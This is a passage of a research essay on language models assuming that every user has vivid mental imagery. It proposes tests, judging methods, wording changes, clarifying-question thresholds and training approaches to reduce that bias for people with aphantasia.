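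Models may also recognise the questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that large models can almost always identify which trait a question from a well-known personality test is meant to measure. A model that recognised the VVIQ could reproduce its published norms without representing people that way in other contexts. Moon and colleagues reduced this risk by using previously unpublished data from 2010. For imagery, researchers could write new scenes in the VVIQ's format, such as a bus shelter in the rain, and give them to people and models.

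Researchers could also ask models directly how many adults in 1,000 would score 32 or less. If a model's answer is 40 but none of the adults it simulates score that low, it has learned the figure but doesn't use it in its simulations.

People differ in more than the vividness of their imagery. The Spontaneous Use of Imagery Scale measures how often people use images in daily life. *Positive Imagery Cognitive Bias Modification in Treatment-Seeking Patients with Major Depression* quotes one of its 12 statements, about visiting a relative: "I almost always have a clear mental picture of him ...". Schmidt and Kirwan (2024), in *Memory retrieval effects as a function of differences in phenomenal experience*, used the Internal Representations Questionnaire, which covers inner speech as well as imagery. Another questionnaire has separate scales for object imagery, spatial imagery and verbal thinking,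 though the review *Imagery ability assessments* criticises its developers for not clearly describing whom it was meant for. To test for the bias with any of these, researchers would need human data as good as those for the VVIQ.

### A test of disclosure

The disclosure test would add a sentence about the user's imagery to the requests from the audit. The sentence could take three forms:

- **A label:** "I have aphantasia."
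- **A plain description:** "When I try to picture something, nothing appears."
- **An indirect cue:** "I was nearly 30 before I realised that some people who count sheep can see the sheep."

Each form should have several wordings, as in the audit by Wohn and colleagues, which used five wordings for autism. For comparison, some conversations should include no disclosure, and others an irrelevant one, such as being left-handed.

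Results from one kind of cue may not hold for others. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled users' race and gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and asked models for medical, salary and legal advice. Different cues for the same race changed the answers in only partly similar ways (r = 0.66 on average), while the same kind of cue had almost the same effect whichever race it signalled (r = 0.98). In some cases, even the direction of the difference between Black and white users depended on the cue.

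One reason is that cues carry other information. The sentence about sheep also reveals the user's rough age and perhaps a sense of humour. A matched control could read: "I was nearly 30 before I realised that some people who count sheep can't see the sheep." This implies that the user does see the sheep and keeps almost everything else the same.

Judges would then mark each answer separately for failing to adapt and for over-adapting. An answer fails to adapt if its main suggestion needs imagery and it offers no alternative, which is a score of 2 in the audit. It over-adapts if it restricts or describes the user without support from anything they said, for example by telling them to avoid novels. Mentioning aphantasia when it is irrelevant also counts as over-adapting, so about half the requests should have nothing to do with imagery, such as one for a lentil soup recipe. *OP-Bench* (2026),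 a test of chatbots with memory, also counts needless repetition and flattery as forms of over-personalisation. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) checks whether a system can answer a general question without forcing in the user's preferences.

An answer can both over-adapt to what a user has disclosed and fail to accommodate it. For example, "Since you have no imagination, keep it simple and picture a beach" insults a user who can't visualize and still gives them an exercise they can't do. Combining the marks for these two errors would also be misleading, since a model that ignored every disclosure would never over-adapt.

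*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models used stored facts about a user when they were relevant and left them out when they weren't. The two skills don't necessarily go together. GPT-5.2 was best at leaving out irrelevant facts, and Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant ones. The median model misused stored facts in 53% of the cases designed to make it do so. The researchers searched for cases that models tend to fail, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

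*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses four yes-or-no checks that help show what went wrong when a model fails to adapt to what a user has disclosed. Judges record whether the answer violates the user's stated preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and is helpful. "Because you have aphantasia, try picturing something simple" acknowledges the disclosure but still violates it. A plain "picture a beach" suggests that the model never took the disclosure into account.

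Adaptation also has to last, so the request could come straight after the disclosure or after 10 or 50 turns about other things. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most models followed a preference less than 10% of the time after ten unrelated turns. Those models date from 2024, but long conversations remain difficult. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates six months of conversation in which users' preferences change, and the best of 25 models answered 52.8% of its questions correctly. Models were especially likely to choose a preference that the user no longer had. The disclosure test could include a similar change, in which a user who said they had no images later reports faint ones.

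Two additions would make failures in long conversations easier to interpret. The first is to remind the model, just before the request, to consider what the user said earlier. On restaurant questions after ten turns, such a reminder raised o1-preview's accuracy from 50% to 98%, so the model still had access to the preference but often didn't use it without the reminder. The second is to run an equally long conversation without any disclosure, because advice can change with length alone. Badawi and Dolatabadi found that models became more directive and asked fewer open questions as conversations went on.

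Researchers can also examine the internal activity of open-weight models. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on this activity, to study what models infer about users from indirect cues. If a model suggests the beach after the remark about sheep, a probe might show whether the model missed the cue or detected it but didn't use it.

### Who should judge the answers?

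People with ordinary imagery may not notice that an instruction depends on it, and people with aphantasia may also miss this if they take the instruction as a figure of speech. The panel should therefore include both, as well as people with faint imagery, little inner speech or SDAM. None of them should know which model wrote an answer. Two people could score each answer independently and pass disagreements to a third, as *OP-Bench* did when checking its test cases.

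People with these traits should also help write the requests and decide what counts as over-adapting. In the interviews by Wohn and colleagues, one autistic participant said an answer "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". A judge who isn't autistic could easily have missed this. But one person with a trait can't speak for everyone who has it, so researchers should report disagreements among the judges as well as the majority vote.

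Scoring thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so an automated judge will probably score most of them. Researchers then need to compare its decisions with people's. Sun and colleagues had one person label 400 claims without seeing the judge's decisions, and the two agreed on 89.8% of them. This is good agreement, but with only one person, it could partly reflect a way of interpreting claims that this person and the judge happen to share.

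Agreement between two automated judges is even weaker evidence. If both were trained on similar text, both may treat "picture a beach" as advice that anyone can follow. They would then agree because they share the bias being tested. Gupta and Buryi cite evidence that automated judges prefer answers from models similar to themselves, so the judge should come from a different family than the models it scores. Sun and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of unsupported claims. That result may be correct, but a model from another company should check it.

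When errors are rare, two judges can agree on most answers and still do no better than chance. If each flags 2% of answers as insulting and they never flag the same one, they agree on 96% of answers, but κ is −0.02 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A similar problem may have contributed to the poor agreement on stereotyping in Gupta and Buryi's test. The sample for human checking should therefore include many answers that the automated judge flagged, as Sun and colleagues' did by taking 100 claims from each category. But researchers can't use such a sample to estimate how common the errors are.

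### What would count against the bias?

Researchers should decide this before they see any results, since almost any pattern could otherwise pass for a typical-mind assumption.

| Test | Would support the bias | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Many answers need imagery and offer no alternative | Such answers are rare on every topic |
| Attribution | The model states as fact that people see images or hear an inner voice | Its certainty roughly matches known prevalence |
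| Distribution | Too few simulated people have faint or absent imagery | The spread differs from human samples no more than they differ from each other |
| Disclosure | The advice stays the same, or changes according to a stereotype | Both kinds of error are rare for all three forms, including after many turns |

"Rare" needs a numerical threshold, such as 5%, and a sample large enough for the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If none of 95 independent answers scored 2, the true rate could still be about 3% (3/95). A difference that isn't statistically significant is not evidence of no difference, especially in a small audit.

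The comparison with people tests whether training exaggerates the assumption. If therapists and models equally often gave advice that depends on imagery, that would count against exaggeration, but the models would still be making the assumption.

The tests could also give conflicting results. A model might include almost no one with aphantasia when it simulates a population, but still offer every anxious user a breathing exercise as well as suggesting that they picture a beach. It would fail the distribution test, but a user who can't picture a beach would have something else to try.

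## What could reduce the bias?

Remedies range in effort from changing a few words of an answer to changing how developers train models. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on advice that relies on mental images. The evidence for them comes mainly from therapy, eyewitness interviews and studies of autistic users.

### Wording that leaves the method open

A model can often tell users what to do without telling them how to do it in their heads. "Picture the route" can become "go through the route by picturing it, describing it in words, or listing the steps". Users benefit without having to disclose anything, even if they don't know that their imagery is unusual. Here are two invented answers, each with a version that leaves the method open.

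| Request | Usual answer | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I memorise the way blood flows through the heart? | Picture the heart in your mind and watch the blood flow through each chamber. | Close the book and take the blood through each chamber in order. You can picture it, describe it in words, or list the steps on paper. |
| How can I calm down before my flight? | Close your eyes and picture a calm beach, with the waves rolling in. | Spend two minutes on something slow and steady. You could picture a calm beach, listen to a recording of waves, or breathe out slowly and count each breath. |

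The open answer about the heart keeps the original task and just lets the user choose the method. Picturing a beach has no exact equivalent for someone who can't form mental images, so the other answer has to offer different ways of calming down.

At least one of the options should need no imagery of any kind. In an article for the Aphantasia Network, Reeder and Mawtus call for therapists to replace visualisation phrases with more inclusive ones. They begin with a typical relaxation script, in which the listener walks towards an ocean, feels the sun and the spray, and hears the waves. The sounds and physical sensations would help some people with aphantasia, but those with no imagery in any sense could not follow any part of the script as written, and replacing "picture" with "imagine" would not help them either.

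Reeder and Mawtus give no data on whether different wording improves therapy. The best evidence for offering alternatives is the eyewitness experiment by Dando and colleagues, in which drawing the scene worked better than picturing it for people with and without imagery. But the researchers assigned people to a method, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would choose from a list.

Open wording can also become too vague to be useful. "Relax in whatever way suits you" avoids assumptions about the user's mind, but it doesn't give an anxious person anything specific to try. Many of the autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed liked concrete, step-by-step answers, which is a reason to name two or three specific methods.

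An obvious objection to the open answers is that they are longer. Those in the table are 12 and 15 words longer than the usual ones, which adds three or four seconds of reading. That is little extra reading for one difference between users, but a model that allowed for every possible difference would be tiresome to read. Developers are also trying to make answers shorter. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 was meant to produce fewer overly long answers, and an earlier update, in March, reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…". An offer like "If you want, I can suggest something without visualisation" closely resembles those phrases, so it is probably better to put the alternative in the advice itself.

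### When is a question worth asking?

A model could also ask whether the user can form mental images. This costs every user a little time, and only a few of them benefit. Let p be the share of users for whom the usual assumption is wrong, C the cost to such a user of acting on it, and q the cost of answering the question. Asking is worthwhile on average when

p × C > q.

About 4.2% of people have faint or absent mental imagery, so asking users about theirs is worthwhile only if a wrong assumption does at least 1/0.042, or about 24, times as much harm as the question. If a wrong assumption affects only the 0.9% with no voluntary images at all, it has to do about 111 times as much harm.

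Designers of AI products use similar rules. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that doesn't know whether to call Bill G. or Bill C., where asking can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. tianpan.co's *Clarification Budgets* (2026), a blog post about AI agents, recommends proceeding without asking when one interpretation is 95% likely, and making it easy for the user to object. More than 95% of people have mental imagery that is better than faint, so a model following this rule would usually assume that a user does too. But the post also recommends requiring more certainty when mistakes are serious, as with surgical records, than when they are minor, as with song suggestions.

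The same reasoning separates a study tip from support after a trauma. The times below are invented, but fairly realistic.

| | Study tip | Trauma support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering the question | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time a user without imagery would waste | 3 minutes | 3 hours, over several sessions |
| Wasted time divided by the cost of asking | 12 | 720 |
| Average time wasted per user if the model doesn't ask | 7.6 seconds | 7.6 minutes |
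| Is it worth asking? | No | Yes |

For the study tip, a question would take up about twice as much of the average user's time as it could save. Open wording may still be worthwhile, because it takes only three or four seconds to read and could save up to 7.6 seconds.

The conclusion about trauma support still holds under less favourable assumptions. In the survey by Reeder and Mawtus, half of the people with aphantasia considered therapy with visual imagery successful, so perhaps only half of the affected users would waste their time. Perhaps only half of those would realise that the question applied to them. The expected saving would then be a quarter of 7.6 minutes, or just under two minutes, which is still far more than 15 seconds. With the 0.9% figure, it would still be about 24 seconds.

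Lost time is a crude measure of the harm a failed exercise does, since the main harm may be that the user comes to believe they are beyond help. Distress can also make a question about the user's imagination harder to answer. Someone in the middle of a panic attack should not have to analyse how they imagine things, and the model can suggest naming objects in the room instead. It would be better to ask before starting a planned exercise, when the user has time to think.

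The 4.2% applies only while the model knows nothing relevant about the user. Suppose a user says that an earlier visualisation exercise "did nothing". If half of people with faint or absent imagery would say this and a tenth of everyone else, the chance that this user has faint or absent imagery rises to

(0.042 × 0.5) / (0.042 × 0.5 + 0.958 × 0.1) = 0.18.

When a user says that picturing a beach "did nothing", asking about their inner experience is worthwhile even if a wrong assumption would be only about six times as bad as asking. A model that responds by suggesting they picture the beach in more detail has missed a good reason to ask.

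The question also has to make sense to someone who thinks "picturing" is a figure of speech. In an invented conversation from another Aphantasia Network article, a therapist asks whether any images come to mind when the client thinks about the future. The client says no, explains aphantasia, and answers several open questions about it. But this client already knew about aphantasia and had been hoping to bring it up. A client who had never heard of it might say "yes, I picture it all the time" and mean only that they think about the future. It would be clearer to ask, "When you try to picture a beach, do you see anything, even faintly, or do you just think about it?"

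A model must also detect when it is assuming that a user has a typical inner life. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* recommends clarifying questions for systems that can calculate their own uncertainty and list the likely alternatives. A model that treats "picture a beach" as something anyone can do will not detect any uncertainty to resolve.

### Instructions and stored preferences

The developer of a meditation or tutoring app can add an instruction to the system prompt. One sentence might be enough: "If an exercise relies on mental images, inner speech or reliving a memory, also offer one that doesn't." The instruction applies to every conversation in the app and requires no retraining.

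Explicit instructions are more promising than a description of the user, because only the instructions reduced advice to mask in Gupta and Buryi's test. They also made answers about 22% longer, adding an average of 84 tokens, compared with 39 for the description alone. A single sentence about imagery would probably add less, since the tested instructions asked for headings and for tasks to be split into small steps, among other things.

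A badly written instruction could do more harm than good. For example, "Never suggest visualisation" would protect a few users but take away an exercise that suits many others. Models may also stop following an instruction in a long conversation, as they do with users' preferences.

Users can also write instructions themselves, but this helps only those who already know what they need. Carik and colleagues found neurodivergent people adjusting their prompts by trial and error and sharing the results in their online communities.

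A chatbot with memory can ask once and use the answer many times. If the answer is useful in n conversations, the threshold for asking falls from about 24 to 24/n. With eight such conversations, asking is worthwhile if a wrong assumption would be about three times as bad as having to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives an example of memory replacing a question. A user asks for "the roster of the giants", which could mean any of three sports teams. The model should normally ask which one, but not if it has stored that the user supports the San Francisco Giants.

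Facts about someone's mind are more sensitive than the name of their baseball team. A partner who shares the account might see them, or the chatbot might pass them to another company's service while booking an appointment. OpenAI tells its models to consider how sensitive information is, and whether the recipient is trustworthy, before sending it to an outside tool. Storing less is safer still. The note "Offer a relaxation method that doesn't need mental pictures" reveals much less than "has aphantasia and complex PTSD", and is more useful to the model.

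Storing a note about what the user needs, rather than a diagnosis, also reduces the risk of stereotyping. Park and colleagues found that a model portrayed autistic characters as socially dependent, and a stored diagnosis could affect every later answer in a similar way. The note should include the situations it applies to, so that the model doesn't apply a preference about relaxation to short stories. Users should be able to read, change and delete the note, because they may learn more about their own imagery or decide that a method works for them after all.

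Park and colleagues propose building models around the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and that the fault is not only the autistic person's. They have not tested this as a remedy. A similar approach would be sensible for imagery. If someone fails at a visualisation exercise, a model could treat this as a poor match between the method and the person, and suggest a different method rather than telling them to keep practising until they can see the image.

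### Training on more kinds of minds

Changing the model itself would help users of every app, including those who write no instructions. Developers could recruit raters who have SDAM, little inner speech or no mental images, and ask them to write examples of advice they find useful.

Adding raters with atypical inner lives in proportion to their share of the population would change little, because ordinary preference training averages over raters and so favours the majority. For example, if five randomly chosen people rate an answer, the chance that any of them has faint or absent imagery is only 19% (1 − 0.958⁵), and even then the other four can outvote that person.

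Developers could instead ask all raters to mark down advice that depends on imagery and offers no alternative. They would also need to give raters better answers to choose from. If both answers in a comparison recommend picturing a beach, the model can't learn from that comparison to suggest anything else, whoever the raters are.

A more ambitious approach keeps the preferences of different groups apart. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one such method in 2024, called MaxMin-RLHF. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference training. Their method sorts raters into groups according to the answers they prefer and learns a separate reward for each group. It then looks for the model whose worst-off group does best:

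maximise, over possible models, the minimum over groups g of the average reward for group g.

In experiments with fairly small language models, this method improved results for the minority group without making them worse for the majority. The groups differed in the kind of answer they liked, and nobody appears to have tried the method with groups that differ in inner experience.

An example with invented scores out of 10 shows what the method would change, and also where it could go wrong.

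| Answer to an anxious user | Typical imagery (95.8%) | Faint or no imagery (4.2%) | Average over all users | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture a beach | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.75 | 2.0 |
| Breathe slowly and count | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.00 | 7.0 |
| Offer both | 7.7 | 6.8 | 7.66 | 6.8 |

Training for the highest average selects the beach, which is nearly useless to the minority. Training for the worst-off group selects counting, but this gives the minority only 0.2 points more than offering both would, and everyone else 0.7 points less. Offering both scores close to the best on each measure, so a rule that gave some weight to both measures would select it.

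The groups' scores are also harder to compare than they appear in the table, because raters usually say only which of two answers they prefer. Adding 5 points to every reward in one group would leave all of its predicted choices the same, so developers need a further assumption to decide which group is worse off. The method may also fail to identify people without mental images as a group, because they are rare and probably agree with everyone else about most answers. Developers could ask raters about their imagery, but they would then have to store sensitive information. They would also have to decide which of the many differences between minds should have their own groups.

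MaxMin-RLHF is one approach to "pluralistic alignment", which aims to make models serve people who want different things. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions of this aim in a 2024 paper. A model can present several reasonable answers at once, adapt to a particular user's perspective, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does.

A model can present several reasonable answers together, for example by offering several relaxation methods, or adapt to the user, such as by following a stored preference. Matching a population's proportions would be useful for simulating survey participants, who should include some people with aphantasia, but not for giving advice.

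### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a rule much like the calculation above. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Instead of asking something trivial, a model can state its assumption and let the user correct it. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask for details first, because a generic card would be of little use. By this standard, a model can offer a study tip and state what it assumes about the user's inner life, but it should ask about the user's mental imagery before designing a long course of imagery exercises.

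In an example closer to open wording, a user wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure. "You should ask your nurse" is acceptable, but "You should ask her" is not, because the user never said the nurse was a woman. The better wording gives the same advice and is only one word longer.

OpenAI also tells models to avoid "pretending to know what the user is going through" when discussing mental health. A chatbot would break this rule if it assured a grieving user that they could still see their father's face whenever they closed their eyes, and the mistake could be painful for someone with aphantasia.

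None of these examples concerns mental imagery, so a model would have to generalise from them to cover it. The rule on assumptions is also a "guideline", the lowest of the five levels of authority in the Model Spec, so developers and users can override it. The developer of a meditation app could instruct the model to lead every user through a visualisation without asking them anything first.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its release notes, an update in December 2025 was mainly about teenagers, and one in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

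*Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It uses human terms such as "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text is in its training. Human concepts of imagination and memory reflect the majority's assumptions, so a developer that wants its model to avoid these assumptions will probably have to say so explicitly.

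Published rules are also not evidence of how models behave. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec in short, everyday conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

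These figures show little about assumptions in particular. The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, including its own, which received the highest score. The researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgements, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Adding a few dozen prompts about imagery, memory and inner speech would be an easy way to test whether the rule on assumptions covers them in practice.

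### Mistaken self-diagnosis and easy agreement

A chatbot that often asks about mental imagery may lead some users to decide, wrongly, that they have aphantasia. People with dim mental images may think that everyone else's are as clear as photographs. Blomkvist and Marks already worry about people diagnosing themselves with an online questionnaire. Open wording carries little of this risk because it offers another method without mentioning aphantasia.

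When the subject comes up, the model can explain the relevant term without applying it to the user. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar case, in which a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI wants the model to describe possible causes and say when to see a doctor, and it counts "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. If a user says they see nothing when they try to picture a beach, the model could reply that some people have no voluntary mental images, that researchers call this aphantasia, and that counting breaths doesn't require any. But a user who could picture things until recently should tell a doctor.

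A model that respects users' reports may also agree with whatever they say about themselves. Suppose a student writes, "I have aphantasia, so I'll never be able to learn anatomy." The model has no good reason to doubt that the student sees no images, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The college students with aphantasia whom Cavazos and colleagues interviewed had found other ways to study. The model should accept the student's account of their experience, disagree that they can't learn anatomy, and suggest labelling a drawing.

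OpenAI's rules against flattery support this, since under them a model should not change its position merely to agree with the user. Similarly, under OpenAI's guidance on delusions, when a user says that television newsreaders can read their thoughts, the model should acknowledge the experience without confirming the claim. Other people can check that claim because it is about the newsreaders, whereas the model cannot check "I see nothing when I close my eyes", which is about the user's own experience.

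Training a model to challenge unsupported premises could worsen the bias if the model also learned to challenge reports of unusual experience. To prevent this, developers could include such reports alongside false claims in the training examples, and train the model to take the user's word for the reports.
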